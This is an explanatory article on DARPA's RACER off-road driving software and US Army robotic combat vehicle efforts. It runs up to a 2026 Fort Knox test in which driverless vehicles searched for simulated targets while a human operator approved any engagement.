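# The October 2026 Fort Knox test of autonomous ground vehicles that search for targets

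## The test in brief and military robot vehicles before 2021

On 15 October 2026, four driverless vehicles searched a firing range at Fort Knox, an Army post in Kentucky, for simulated enemy targets. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's agency for high-risk research, ran the test at the request of US European Command, the military headquarters for operations in Europe. The vehicles drove and detected possible targets by themselves, and a human operator decided whether to attack. The exercise ended with a simulated rocket strike on a target about 300 yards away. The vehicles came from RACER (Robotic Autonomy in Complex Environments with Resiliency), a DARPA programme for off-road driving software that began in 2021, although *Army tests autonomous robots that hunt enemy targets* (Campbell and Slayton, 2026) called the test an Army demonstration.

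The Fort Knox test combined abilities that had been developed years apart. By 2005, vehicles could follow a desert track without a driver, and the US Army later fired machine guns from robots by remote control. It took longer to develop vehicles that could cross rough, unmapped country at a useful speed with nobody steering.

### Terms and the steps from search to engagement

An unmanned ground vehicle (UGV) is a land vehicle with no one aboard. *Artificial Intelligence Enabled Ground Vehicles* (2023), a survey from the Pentagon's Defense Systems Information Analysis Center (DSIAC), lists uses for UGVs that include scanning for enemy threats, relaying images of targets and informing the decision to engage them, which in military usage means using a weapon against them.

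Under remote control, a person somewhere else watches pictures from the vehicle's cameras and steers over a radio link. Each moving vehicle needs its own operator, and remote control stops working if the link fails. Under autonomy, the vehicle's own software steers. Engineers call this software an autonomy stack because each layer works on the output of the one below. Perception software turns camera and laser data into a description of the ground, planning software chooses a path across it, and control software converts the path into steering, throttle and brake commands. A stack can be used on more than one vehicle. Inside Unmanned Systems' *DARPA's RACER Program Crosses Finish Line* describes RACER's main product as a reusable stack for driving off road, at speed and without GPS.

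A vehicle's payload is what it carries for its mission, such as a camera mast, a small drone, a smoke generator or a machine gun. The operator is the person in charge of the vehicle. Operators drive remotely controlled robots, but at Fort Knox they gave the vehicles tasks, reviewed what the vehicles found and decided on any attack.

Finding and attacking an enemy takes five steps: search, detect, identify, decide and fire. Suppose a platoon posts a UGV with a camera and a rocket launcher above a valley road. To search, a soldier can turn the camera with a joystick, or software can sweep it back and forth. Detecting means noticing that something is there, such as a dark shape at the tree line, and can be done by a soldier watching the screen or a program trained on images. Identifying means establishing that the shape is an enemy armoured vehicle and not a tractor or a friendly truck. A soldier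 can zoom in to check, or software can label the shape. The decision to attack depends on more than the label, since there may be civilians near the road or orders to hold fire, but a programmer could still reduce it to a rule, such as attacking anything labelled "tank" inside a marked area. Firing means releasing the weapon, on a signal from a person's switch or from a program.

So a designer can automate any of the five steps and leave the others to a person. At Fort Knox, the operator and the machines shared the search. The operator received a satellite image of a simulated threat and sent the team to look, according to 商傳媒's *美國防部測試人機協作戰車 AI偵測目標人類握攻擊權* (2026), a Taiwanese news report. The lead vehicle handled detection, stopping by itself when its software marked a potential target. The operator and the vehicle shared identification, because the operator could review what the vehicle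 had found. The operator controlled the last two steps and "has to approve any type of engagement", according to DARPA, as quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon tests pack hunting with autonomous war robots*. A vehicle can thus drive autonomously without being an autonomous weapon system, which US policy defines as a weapon that can select and engage targets, once activated, without further action by an operator.

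### Why open ground is harder than a road

Software that drives on roads can assume that there are lanes, that the surface is smooth, that a detailed map exists, and that almost anything sticking up from the surface is an obstacle to avoid. Off road, that last assumption fails because a vehicle can drive through tall grass, and a ditch, which does not stick up, can end the mission.

Grass is hard for robot vehicles to handle because it reflects a laser scanner's pulses much as a low wall would. The scanner measures distance by timing those reflections. A vehicle whose software treats every such reflection as a solid object will stop at the edge of each meadow, while one that treats grass as passable will eventually hit a rock hidden in it.

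From a sensor at height *h*, a ditch of width *w* that begins at distance *d* fills an angle of roughly *hw*/(*d*(*d* + *w*)), so beyond a few metres the angle shrinks with the square of the distance. For example, a vehicle might have a sensor two metres up, brake at 4 metres per second squared on loose soil, and need half a second for its software to react. At 5 metres per second (11 miles per hour) it needs about 5.6 metres to stop, and at that range a ditch one metre wide fills some 3 degrees of the view. At 10 metres per second it needs 17.5 metres, and at that range the same ditch fills about a third of a degree. Doubling the speed therefore makes the ditch appear almost nine times smaller at the point where the software must detect it. The crest of a hill also hides whatever lies behind it, and a vehicle that takes a hillside at the wrong angle can roll over.

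The vehicle also cannot rely on a map. Maps and satellite images rarely show ruts, fallen trunks or recent washouts. GPS signals weaken under trees, and in a war an enemy will try to jam them.

*Pushing Limits of Off-Road Autonomy in DARPA's RACER Program* (2022), from the National Robotics Engineering Center at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh, describes an all-terrain vehicle that the center helped to develop. The vehicle drove itself through high grass, over rocks and ruts, and around trees, ditches and lakes, using software that had to decide quickly on limited information. Matt Travers, who led the university's team, said that rough terrain and high speed are each difficult alone and a real challenge together. The ditch arithmetic supports him, because a vehicle that detects a ditch late can stop in time only if it is moving slowly.

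### From the Grand Challenges to Crusher

DARPA's first public attempt at the problem was a race for 15 driverless vehicles on 13 March 2004. It offered a million dollars to the fastest to finish a 142-mile course through the Mojave Desert. None finished, and Carnegie Mellon's Sandstorm went farthest, covering a little over seven miles before it got stuck on a bend.

The agency repeated the race on 8 October 2005, when 23 vehicles competed on a 132-mile desert course for a prize of two million dollars. Five vehicles finished. Stanford University's Stanley won in 6 hours and 54 minutes, an average of about 19 miles per hour. The other finishers included TerraMax, a heavy truck from Oshkosh, a maker of military vehicles.

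Going from seven miles to 132 in 19 months was a large improvement, but the race was easier than the military task in one respect. Much of the course followed dirt roads and trails, and two hours before the start DARPA gave each team a file of GPS points that marked the route and its width. The software had to stay inside this corridor and avoid obstacles, but it did not have to find a passable way across a hillside. The third race, the 2007 Urban Challenge, moved further from open country. Vehicles had to handle intersections, parking and merging traffic, which are problems for a robotaxi more than for a military scout vehicle. Carnegie Mellon won with a vehicle called Boss.

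The National Robotics Engineering Center names two earlier DARPA off-road programmes as the foundation of RACER. They were PerceptOR (Perception for Off-Road) and UPI, which joined PerceptOR's software to an unmanned combat vehicle. Both worked on perceiving natural ground well enough for a vehicle to plan its own path through it, a problem the Grand Challenge corridor had left out. The center's test vehicle for UPI was Crusher, a six-wheeled machine of several tons that could climb over obstacles a car would have to avoid. Such a sturdy chassis means that fewer of the software's mistakes matter, but it doesn't help the vehicle see a ditch from farther away.

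### The Robotic Combat Vehicle and Project Origin

The Army's main programme for robots that could fight was the Robotic Combat Vehicle (RCV). The Congressional Research Service's *The Army's Robotic Combat Vehicle (RCV) Program* (2025) describes its history. The robots were to scout for and escort crewed armoured vehicles, deter ambushes and guard the flanks of armoured formations. Operators would control them from inside the crewed vehicles. The Army hoped that better autonomous navigation software might one day let a single operator handle several robots.

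A plan of January 2019 foresaw three sizes.

| Variant | Weight | Transport | Weapons | If the enemy destroys it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light | up to 10 tons | helicopter | limited, such as anti-tank missiles or recoilless weapons | acceptable ("expendable") |
| Medium | 10 to 20 tons | C-130 aircraft | able to defeat light to medium armour | tolerable, but it should survive better than the Light ("durable") |
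| Heavy | 20 to 30 tons | C-17 aircraft, two at a time | able to defeat all known enemy armoured vehicles | to be avoided; it should survive as well as a crewed vehicle |

In January 2020 the Army announced awards to QinetiQ North America for four Light prototypes and to Textron for four Medium ones. The Army planned to use the prototypes in experiments to find out whether the technology and the tactics were mature enough to justify a purchase.

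Project Origin was related to the RCV but more practical. The Army's Ground Vehicle Systems Center assembled robots quickly, gave them to soldiers and used the results to shape the RCV's requirements. According to Mobility Engineering Technology's *Army Special Operations Forces Train with Robotic Combat Vehicles*, Green Berets of the 1st Special Forces Group spent two weeks with the vehicles at Dugway Proving Ground in Utah, firing M240 and M2 machine guns and the MK19 automatic grenade launcher from them by day and by night. The detachment's commander thought the robots were most useful for keeping distance between soldiers and the enemy.

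The fullest public account of Origin in an exercise describes one at Hohenfels, Germany, where 5,600 troops from more than ten countries trained in May and June 2022. *US Army tests ground robotics in multinational exercise* (Aliotta, 2022) reports that the soldiers who played the enemy used Origin vehicles with a smoke generator, a tethered drone, electronic warfare equipment and a remotely operated weapon station for the Javelin anti-tank missile. The gunner of such a station aims through a camera and fires from somewhere else. In terms of the five steps, the robot moves the sensor and the weapon forward, while a person identifies, decides and fires.

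Origin's most effective use in Germany was laying smoke. When the mock enemy raided a refuelling point for attack helicopters, the robots' operators took the chance to cover the whole site. The helicopters could not take off until the air cleared, and by then they had missed the air assault they were supposed to stop. The robots affected the fight, but people decided when to use them. The Army's command in Europe had asked for the robots because it wanted to learn whether the Army was developing the right technology for that theatre. European Command's request to DARPA four years later was about nearly the same question.

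Both efforts relied on the Robotic Technology Kernel, the Army's own library of autonomy software, and the RCV had trouble with it. The Congressional Research Service reports that even optimistic Army leaders conceded that the software was not yet good enough and that soldiers could use the early robots only in limited kinds of mission. After a trial of off-road software in June 2024, one official said that "industry is nowhere near where people think in terms of off-road autonomy", so the Army could not simply have solved the problem by buying software from a contractor.

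The vehicle also kept changing. In September 2023 the Army chose McQ, Textron, General Dynamics Land Systems and Oshkosh to build two prototypes each, for about $24.72 million in all (John 2023, *Army selects four companies for Robotic Combat Vehicle prototypes*). By March 2024 the Army had merged the three sizes into one vehicle on a common chassis, and a first unit was due to receive it in fiscal year 2028. A year later Textron's Ripsaw 3 had won the competition, industry sources told the trade publication Breaking Defense, but no contract followed. On 1 May 2025 the general in charge of the Army's ground combat programmes emailed his staff that "RCV will stop development". Breaking Defense's *Army to cancel planned Robotic Combat Vehicle award, pause howitzer competition* quotes the email and an Army source who objected to choosing a single supplier and paying "almost $3 million per copy".

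Defense Daily's *Army Ends ITEP, FTUAS, RCV Development, HAC-D Seeks Details On Planned Cuts* reported that two senior defence officials had confirmed the cancellation of the RCV's development, whereas the Congressional Research Service judged that the Army was moving in a different and less costly direction. Later events fit both descriptions. The Army had dropped the Ripsaw purchase, but Breaking Defense's *Army moving out with cheaper Robotic Combat Vehicle competition* (2025) reported that in August 2025 it asked industry for an "Unmanned Ground Commercial Robotic Vehicle" at under $650,000. That is less than a quarter of the $3 million apiece that had caused the objection, and it is closer to the original idea of a scout cheap enough for a commander to risk losing.

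The Army also changed its approach to software. Breaking Defense (2025) wrote that, for a separate effort to put robots into its formations, the Army planned to hire a company to install autonomy software in robots it already owned. The U.S. Army's *Army awards three OTA agreements for UxS Autonomy* announced further deals with commercial suppliers, with demonstrations planned for May 2026. John (2026), in *U.S. Army announces vendors for Infantry Last Tactical Mile Operations*, reported that in August 2026 the Army picked six vendors for small autonomous vehicles that would carry supplies forward and wounded soldiers back. Hauling ammunition is less demanding than scouting for tanks, and a slow or hesitant robot can still be useful for it.

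Slowness nearly disqualifies a robot scout, because an escort that crosses a field at walking pace either holds up the armoured column it is supposed to protect or falls behind it. In early 2021 the Army Research Laboratory was still gathering basic data. Defense One's *US Army Tests Autonomous Vehicle in Maryland* (2021) describes the first fully autonomous tests on a 200-acre site at Aberdeen Proving Ground, where researchers recorded how fallen branches, rocks and bumpy ground looked to a robot's sensors. They had previously relied mostly on simulation, and wanted the field data partly to correct it. The U.S. Army has described the goal of such research as off-road navigation for combat vehicles "at operational speed", meaning fast enough to be useful in battle. In 2021 its armed robots still needed a human driver to travel off-road at that speed.

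## RACER: software for driving off road, 2021 to January 2026

DARPA began RACER in 2021 to make the driver unnecessary. The programme's official page, *RACER*, gives the minimum goal as software that moves vehicles off road "at speeds on par with a human driver". The agency was paying for algorithms, not new vehicles or sensors, so it gave every team the same vehicle. Any difference in the teams' performance would then come from their software.

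In October 2021 DARPA chose three teams, from Carnegie Mellon University, the University of Washington and NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), the centre in California that builds Mars rovers. The teams received their first vehicles a month later.

### The two vehicles

The RACER fleet vehicle is a Polaris RZR, a commercial off-road buggy that is 11 feet long and weighs about two tons with its equipment. Carnegie Robotics fitted it with roll protection, computers and sensors. DARPA's *RACER Revs Up for Checkered Flag Goal of High-Speed, Off-Road Autonomy* (2022) lists several laser scanners (lidars), pairs of stereo cameras, colour and infrared cameras, radar, inertial sensors, and event sensors, which register changes in brightness instead of taking whole pictures. Together these sensors produced four terabytes of data an hour. The software had to turn this data into a steering angle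 and a throttle or brake setting many times a second.

DARPA also gave the teams over 100 terabytes of recordings from more than 500 kilometres of terrain. It hired Duality Robotics and Intel Federal to build simulated landscapes so that the teams could test parts of their software without going into the field.

The second vehicle, the RACER Heavy Platform, came later. It weighs 12 tons, is 20 feet long and runs on tracks. Carnegie Robotics built it on the Textron M5, a chassis the Army had already used in its Robotic Combat Vehicle experiments. It steers by running one track faster than the other, unlike the buggy, which turns its front wheels as a car does. According to DARPA's *RACER Speeds Into a Second Phase With Robotic Fleet Expansion* (2024), the agency used two radically different vehicles because it wanted software that could drive either.

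Moving the software from one vehicle to another is difficult because whether ground is passable depends on the vehicle as well as the terrain. A twelve-ton tracked vehicle will flatten a bush that stops a buggy, but it may not fit through a gap between two trees that the buggy can drive through. A team that moves its software between the two has to change how the software rates the ground as well as how it steers.

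### From sensor data to a map of risk

*RoadRunner* (Frey, Patel and colleagues, 2024) describes JPL's software, X-Racer. The software first works out how the vehicle has moved by combining successive laser scans with inertial readings, so it does not depend on GPS. A neural network then sorts the pixels of four camera images into classes such as trail, ground, vegetation, rock and sky. JPL trained this network on hand-labelled images and on images rendered in a simulator.

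The software gives each laser point the label of the pixel it falls on, then collects the labelled points in a three-dimensional grid that moves with the vehicle. The grid is 100 metres long, 100 metres wide and 30 metres high, and is divided into 37.5 million cells, each 20 centimetres on a side.

Next the software estimates the height of the ground in each column of the grid, starting from the lowest cell that contains anything. Rules written by JPL's engineers correct the estimate for plants. If the software calculates a probability above 50% that a cell belongs to a tree, it treats the cell as an obstacle up to 2.5 metres above the ground. It can ignore higher branches, so the vehicle can drive under a canopy.

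The software uses the heights and labels to compute the risk to a wheel in each 20-centimetre square of ground. Slopes, roughness, rocks and holes all increase the risk. The software also tracks how densely the laser points cover each square, since a height based on two or three points may be badly wrong. It therefore produces a range of possible risks for each square, which it must reduce to one number between 0 (safe) and 1 (unsafe).

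JPL does this with the conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average of only the worst outcomes. Suppose a patch of tall grass has a 90% chance of being harmless, with a risk of 0.1, and a 10% chance of hiding a rock, with a risk of 1. The rough soil beside it always has a risk of 0.3. The average risk of the grass is 0.19, so a planner that minimized average risk would send the vehicle through the grass. But the worst fifth of outcomes for the grass are half rock and half harmless grass, with an average risk of 0.55. A planner that minimized this CVaR would send the vehicle over the soil. An engineer can make the vehicle more cautious by averaging over a smaller share of the worst outcomes.

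The University of Washington team tried to drive without lasers. Lasers return few points from far away, dust and snow interfere with them, and an enemy can detect them. *TerrainNet* (Meng, Hatch and colleagues, 2023) describes a single network trained to turn camera images, including stereo images that give depth, directly into a map about 50 metres square. Each map took 28 milliseconds. The team used lasers only to prepare the training data. For each cell of the map, the network predicts the lowest and highest points of whatever stands on the ground, so that a planner can tell a small bush from a large one. It also predicts the height of anything hanging overhead.

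TerrainNet mapped harmless ground much better than dangerous objects. The team scored it by overlap, the area where prediction and reality agree divided by the area that either covers, so 1 is perfect. Grass scored 0.93 and dirt 0.77, but rocks scored 0.27 and trees 0.15. Part of the gap comes from the measure. If the network places a rock 80 centimetres wide one 40-centimetre cell to the side, the overlap falls to a third, while the same shift hardly changes the score of a meadow. Still, Meng and colleagues list small, lethal rocks among the things the network may miss.

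The network also predicts terrain that the cameras cannot see, such as the far side of a crest. In *RACER's finish line* (2026), DARPA compares its software to a driver who does not brake at every hilltop, because roads seldom end there. Such a guess lets a vehicle keep its speed, but it is dangerous if the software treats it as a measurement. TerrainNet did not estimate its own uncertainty, and Meng and colleagues warn that it could predict that the other side of a cliff is a ramp.

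More recent work uses such estimates. *TravSUITE* (2026) describes a system that learns to fill in maps and rate terrain without human labels, and adjusts its caution according to its uncertainty. In field tests, this combination reduced navigation errors by 80% and made the vehicle 5% faster. The extra caution did not slow the vehicle, probably because it spent less time recovering from mistakes.

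### Faster maps and longer range

X-Racer ran its steps one after another, and the whole chain took over half a second. At 15 metres per second (34 miles per hour), the highest speed that Frey and colleagues give for X-Racer, the vehicle travels more than 7.5 metres in that time. To shorten the delay, they trained one network, RoadRunner, to produce a map of heights and risks directly from camera and laser data. RoadRunner took about 0.14 seconds, in which the vehicle travels 2.1 metres at the same speed.

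The team trained RoadRunner with self-supervised learning, so nobody had to label the training data by hand. From 40 metres away, a vehicle has too few laser points to rate the ground around a tree, but a few seconds later it is beside the tree and X-Racer can rate that ground well. The team ran recorded drives through X-Racer, combined the maps from a 60-second window, and used the result as the correct answer for the earlier images. RoadRunner learned to predict from a distance what X-Racer could establish only from close by.

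On ground excluded from the training data, RoadRunner cut the average height error from 33 to 24 centimetres and nearly halved the squared error of the risk estimates. 41% of the squares it marked as hazardous were actually hazardous, compared with 22% for X-Racer. But it found only 30% of all hazardous squares, compared with 32% for X-Racer.

Those figures are low for a vehicle meant to drive fast, but they cover the whole 100-metre map, including ground behind trees and crests. The software redraws the map several times a second as the vehicle gets closer, so a hazard it misses at 45 metres may appear at 20. A more serious limit is that the correct answers came from X-Racer. Lasers often miss wire fences, and wire is a common military obstacle. A fence that X-Racer never detected would count as safe ground both in training and in the score.

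A longer detection range can raise the safe speed more than a shorter delay can. A vehicle that brakes at 4 metres per second squared, as in the ditch example, and that detects hazards at 25 metres and reacts in half a second, can drive at up to 12.3 metres per second (27 miles per hour) and still stop in time. Cutting the delay to 0.14 seconds raises this speed to 13.6 metres per second (30 miles per hour). Doubling the detection range to 50 metres while keeping the half-second delay raises it to 18.1 metres per second (40 miles per hour).

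*RoadRunner M&M* (Patel, Frey and colleagues, 2024) extended the map to 100 metres in every direction. It kept 20-centimetre squares within 50 metres, to suit the width of the vehicle's tyres, and used 80-centimetre squares for the longer range. In one test scene the new network marked a tree 45 metres ahead and a group of obstacles at about 80 metres, both of which X-Racer missed. X-Racer still did better in the near map, where it flagged 54% of the hazardous squares against the network's 27%, although X-Racer could rate only about 70% of the near map's area.

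For a field run near Pasadena, the team combined the network's long-range map with X-Racer's near map. The vehicle completed a 400-metre course through five waypoints at up to 12 metres per second. A single run of that length is too short to show how often the system fails, and Patel and colleagues left tests over tens of kilometres to future work.

### Choosing a path by sampling

JPL's software planned where to drive in two stages, according to Patel and colleagues. Five times a second, one planner looked for a route over the next 100 metres, so that the vehicle would start to turn before it reached a dense group of trees. Another planner used the detailed near map to set the steering, throttle and brake twenty times a second.

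The second planner, like the University of Washington's, uses model predictive path integral control (MPPI). It generates thousands of candidate plans by randomly changing the commands in its previous plan. For each candidate, it uses a model of the vehicle to predict the path over the next few seconds, then adds up the risks along that path and the distance that would remain to the goal. It then averages the commands of all the candidates, giving more weight to those with lower totals.

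The planner computes exp(−*S*ₖ/λ) for each candidate *k*, where *S*ₖ is the candidate's cost and λ is a positive number that the engineers choose. It then divides each of these values by their sum to get the weights. The version in *Information Theoretic Model Predictive Control* (2017) first subtracts the lowest cost from every cost, which leaves the weights unchanged but keeps the computer from having to handle extremely small numbers.

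Suppose there are only three candidates, with costs of 10, 12 and 20, and λ is 2. Negative angles mean steering left.

| Steering | Cost | Cost minus lowest | exp(−difference/2) | Weight | Steering × weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −5° | 10 | 0 | 1 | 0.73 | −3.64° |
| 0° | 12 | 2 | 0.37 | 0.27 | 0° |
| +10° | 20 | 10 | 0.007 | 0.005 | +0.05° |

The last column adds up to about −3.6 degrees, so the vehicle steers gently left. The right turn has twice the cost of the left turn but less than a hundredth of its weight, because weight falls exponentially as cost rises.

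Engineers call λ the temperature. *Model Predictive Control via Probabilistic Inference* (2025) explains that a small λ concentrates the weight on the best candidates and a large one spreads it out. With λ at 0.5, the vehicle in the example would steer −4.9 degrees, almost the same as the best candidate. With λ at 10, it would steer only −0.6 degrees, because the right turn, a poor candidate, would then count for 17% of the average.

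If a tree stands straight ahead and the candidates pass it equally well on the left and right, averaging them produces a path into the tree. A small λ helps when one side scores even slightly better. Frequent replanning also helps because each new set of candidates starts from the last plan, so once that plan veers to one side, most of the candidates will too.

In a real planner, each candidate is a whole sequence of commands. In *Low Frequency Sampling in Model Predictive Path Integral Control* (2024), Vlahov, Gibson and colleagues used 6,144 candidates, each with 250 steps of 0.02 seconds, and ran the process three times for every plan. Each plan therefore required about 4.6 million simulated steps to cover five seconds of driving. The method is practical because graphics processors can simulate the candidates in parallel.

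The vehicle's steering wheel takes about two seconds, or 100 simulation steps, to turn from full right to full left. If the planner draws a new random change at every step, the changes to the left and right mostly cancel out, and hardly any candidate contains a sharp turn. Vlahov and colleagues instead drew changes that vary slowly over time, as a human driver's steering does. In tests on the vehicle and in simulation, this worked as well as the usual method or better.

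The cost also has to reflect speed. In TerrainNet's field tests, Meng and colleagues multiplied the terrain cost by the square of the speed, so doubling the speed quadrupled the cost of hitting a bush. To prevent rollovers, they computed |κ*v*² + *g* sin θ| / cos θ, where *v* is the speed, κ the curvature of the path (one divided by the turning radius), *g* the acceleration of gravity and θ the sideways tilt of the ground. If the result exceeded a limit set for the vehicle, they added a very large cost. For a turn with a radius of 20 metres on a 10-degree side slope, the result is 4.2 metres per second squared at 7 metres per second and 6.8 at 10, if the slope and the turn push the vehicle the same way. The planner can avoid the added cost by slowing down or taking a wider turn.

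All of this relies on the model that predicts the vehicle's path, and a buggy responds to steering differently on loose sand than on a dry trail. Gibson, Alavilli and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamics Modeling using Visual Terrain Features for High-Speed Autonomous Off-Road Driving*, combined equations for tyres, brakes and steering with a neural network that corrects them according to how the ground under each wheel looks. They trained it on about two million five-second stretches of driving, mostly in the Mojave Desert. The images reduced the prediction error by about 10%, but they did not help for ground more than 30 metres ahead, because plants hid too much of the surface and the laser points were too sparse. *Meta-Learning Online Dynamics Model Adaptation in Off-Road Autonomous Driving* (2025) covers another approach, adjusting the model during the drive.

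### The field experiments

DARPA held a field experiment roughly every six months. The first took place in March and April 2022 at the Army's National Training Center at Fort Irwin, in the Mojave Desert. The teams completed more than 40 autonomous runs of about two miles each and reached speeds just under 20 miles per hour. According to DARPA's *RACER's Off-Road Autonomous Vehicles Teams Expand to a Second Course Location* (2022), the teams' biggest difficulty was identifying and avoiding obstacles at higher speeds. These ranged from obstacles that could do little harm to rocks and ditches that could badly damage a vehicle.

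The second experiment took place at Camp Roberts, California, in September 2022. DARPA chose the site for its larger and steeper hills, where a vehicle has to keep control on slippery descents and plan further ahead.

In March 2023 the teams returned to Fort Irwin, and for the first time some vehicles ran with nobody aboard. A safety operator followed in a chase vehicle. DARPA's *RACER's off-road autonomous vehicles teams navigate third test* (2023) reports more than 55 driverless runs of roughly four to 11 miles, at up to about 25 miles per hour. The 12 vehicles covered 246 miles in 24.6 hours on the course.

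That is an average of 10 miles per hour across country, though the RACER vehicles could drive at 25 miles per hour in places. The hours may include stops, but the median speed was similar in the JPL driving logs that Gibson and colleagues used, at 4.7 metres per second, or 10.5 miles per hour. Those logs came from a year of autonomous driving in four environments. Stanley had been almost twice as fast in the 2005 Grand Challenge, but on an easier, marked route.

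The runs averaged less than four and a half miles (246 miles over more than 55 runs), so most must also have been near the short end of the range. Stuart Young, who managed RACER for DARPA, said the common vehicles made it possible to compare the software with human drivers. But the agency's announcement included no human driver's time for the same courses, so it is unclear how close the teams had come to the programme's goal.

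The third experiment ended the first phase. For the second phase, DARPA doubled the speed targets and required fewer human interventions. Two teams remained, and Carnegie Mellon was no longer among them. The University of Washington worked with Overland AI, a company that had grown out of the university's research, and JPL worked with the Georgia Institute of Technology, Duality Robotics and Offroad Autonomy.

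The fourth experiment, in Texas in late 2023, was a better test of adaptability because neither team had driven in the area or received data from it, and DARPA allowed no practice before the official runs. The ground included dense vegetation, creek crossings and hidden ditches. The unoccupied buggies completed over 30 runs of three to 10 miles, more than 150 miles in all, at up to 30 miles per hour. DARPA reported equivalent results at night. The teams could improve their software during the event, but only on site.

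The heavy platform first appeared there and drove more than 30 miles. It followed set routes, so the drive tested its controls and sensors more than its ability to find its own way. The eighth and last experiment took place at Fort Irwin. DARPA announced it in January 2026 as proof that the perception software worked, but gave no distances, speeds or comparison with a human driver.

### How often a person had to step in

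An intervention is when a person has to stop the vehicle or take over. How often this happens may matter more to an army than top speed, because a vehicle that needs help every half mile has most of the drawbacks of remote control.

DARPA said after the third experiment that the teams had reduced their interaction with the vehicles, and it set stricter targets for the second phase. It did not give an intervention rate in its announcements of the first, third and fourth experiments or in its closing statement.

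In one team's research, Meng and colleagues tested TerrainNet on a 1.1-kilometre route over hills in deep snow, where the vehicle averaged 3.2 metres per second and needed two interventions. At that rate it would need about 12 interventions on a four-mile course. Snow was an unusually hard test because the original training data contained none. The interventions came mainly from slipping wheels, which made the software miscalculate how far the vehicle had moved, rather than from errors in reading the terrain.

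Two research projects from July 2026 report large reductions in interventions. *Distilling Global Traversability Priors for Image-based Affordance Prediction in Off-road Environments* (2026) addresses vehicles that get stuck in dead ends because their maps don't extend far enough. The method uses camera images to rate each edge of the known map by how promising the ground beyond it looks. Over five courses, the vehicle needed two interventions, compared with 16 without these ratings. But the five courses took only 326 seconds in total, so even the improved system needed help about every two and three-quarter minutes.

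*Learning Traversability for Long Horizon Off-Road Navigation* (2026) used map data and 1,130 kilometres of recorded drives to plan long routes in advance. On a Clearpath Warthog, a robot much smaller than a RACER buggy, this reduced interventions by 85%. The robot's routes were within 5.5% of the length of a human's, compared with 13.9% for a short-range planner. Both projects suggest that many interventions happen because a vehicle picks a poor route rather than because it hits something. Neither shows how many miles a combat-sized vehicle can go without help.

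### Mine clearing at Fort Hood

In October 2025 soldiers of the 36th Engineer Brigade used the heavy platform in an exercise at Fort Hood, Texas, to practice breaching, which means opening a lane through a minefield. The vehicle towed an M58 mine-clearing line charge, a rocket that pulls a long string of explosives across the field. The explosives then set off the mines beneath them. Normally a crew has to bring the charge to the edge of the minefield, often under fire.

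The software had not been used with this trailer before. Young told the defence publication Janes that the team had to adjust the vehicle's controls so that it would not flip itself or the trailer. For *DARPA unmanned vehicle undergoes first integration with US Army MICLIC*, Roaten also interviewed Corporal Lameka Bird, who operated the vehicle in rehearsal. Contractors had taught the basics of the interface in about an hour, and she compared it to a video game. This is good evidence that soldiers can learn the system quickly, although Bird was already certified to drive the Army's crewed breaching vehicle.

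According to Roaten, the vehicle had one mode in which it navigated between waypoints and another in which a soldier drove it with a controller like that of an Xbox. The Army's own description, *RACER Autonomy Enhances 36th Engineer Brigade Live-Fire Exercise* (Davis, 2025), calls the vehicle "semi-autonomous" and reports that it carried the charge over rugged terrain to its firing point. DARPA called it autonomous but did not say how much of the route it drove without the controller. The exercise showed that the software could handle a vehicle six times as heavy as the buggy, with a trailer behind it, but it is weaker evidence that the vehicle could do the job without a driver.

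### Reconnaissance at the National Training Center

The following month, soldiers of the 11th Armored Cavalry Regiment used the buggies at Fort Irwin. The regiment plays the enemy in force-on-force exercises, in which two sides manoeuvre against each other. Its reconnaissance squadron sent buggies with surveillance equipment on long scouting missions. DARPA said the soldiers had never had this capability before.

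This was a more realistic test than the earlier experiments, because in a force-on-force exercise the soldiers choose where to send the vehicle and the other side has reason to look for it. On a DARPA course, the engineers know the route and nobody is trying to find the vehicle. Young said robots could take over from human scouts who go 12 or 15 kilometres into enemy territory, but DARPA did not report how far the robots went, what they found or whether the other side caught them.

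DARPA quoted one soldier, Sergeant First Class Gavin Ros, who said that the system was "working very well for what we need it to". DARPA was closing the programme and would naturally choose a satisfied user to quote, but the squadron was at least using the vehicles for its own mission. DARPA took a similar combination of fleet vehicle and surveillance equipment to Fort Knox 11 months later.

### Retraining in a day

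In DARPA's closing statement of January 2026, Young said that retraining a model for new terrain, which would normally take weeks, could now be done in a day. Inside GNSS's *DARPA's RACER Autonomy Stack Shows Ground Vehicles Can Navigate Without GPS* reported that the final experiment served to validate this process. Neither account gives the amount of data the teams used or describes how the vehicles drove before and after retraining. DARPA also used its statement to urge private equity firms to invest in the technology, which is a reason to look for other evidence.

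The teams' own work makes the time plausible. Meng and colleagues labelled only 15 laser scans to prepare TerrainNet for snow, compared with 6,000 for the original network. RoadRunner needed no hand labels. Its data set came from about an hour and a half of driving, and the team trained the model on a single graphics card. A team could probably collect that much data in a morning and have a new model by the next day.

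It is less certain whether the new model drives well. RoadRunner found 90% of the hazardous squares on the drives it had trained on, but 30% on new ground in the same part of California. Patel and colleagues tested their later network without retraining in a desert, a dense forest and a canyon, and on a beach. It estimated heights well and recognised most risks, but it sometimes missed small Joshua trees in the desert. In the canyon it mistook a bridge overhead for high, dangerous ground, probably because the training data contained nothing similar. A day of local driving data could correct such mistakes if it included these kinds of objects.

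The Texas experiment is the best public evidence that the software could handle new terrain, since the teams arrived with no data and still completed over 150 miles. But the experiment took place two years before the claim, and DARPA published no intervention rate to compare with later results.

Self-supervised training is also limited because a vehicle must first drive over the new kind of ground, and a scout cannot do that in enemy-held territory. Soldiers would have to collect the data on their own side of the line and hope that the ground beyond it is similar. Young's claim about how long retraining takes is believable, but it is still unclear how safely and how fast a vehicle drives after that day.

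### Overland AI and Field AI

Two companies continued the work. Field AI came out of DARPA-funded research at JPL, and Overland AI came out of the University of Washington's Robot Learning Laboratory. Byron Boots, Overland AI's co-founder and chief executive, helped develop TerrainNet. Overland AI's software drove the heavy platform at Fort Hood.

Overland AI also sells its own vehicle, ULTRA. In July 2025 American soldiers tried it in the country of Georgia, where it carried supplies for mortar units. *U.S. Army tests innovative autonomous tactical vehicle prototype* (Ostendorf, 2025) lists a top speed of 35 miles per hour, a load of up to 1,000 pounds and a range of 100 miles at 20 miles per hour. These are specifications, not results from the trial. Boots said that ULTRA costs less than a tenth as much as a traditional crewed combat vehicle.

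Soldiers could program the vehicle's route in advance and supervise it as long as it had a connection. Private First Class Jonathan Brooks, a mortarman who had trained on it in Germany two months earlier, was at first apprehensive about the AI. After watching the vehicle change course to find a clear path, he thought of it as a tool that assisted him. European Command directed the exercise and later asked DARPA for the Fort Knox test.

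## How vehicles recognise targets and work as a team

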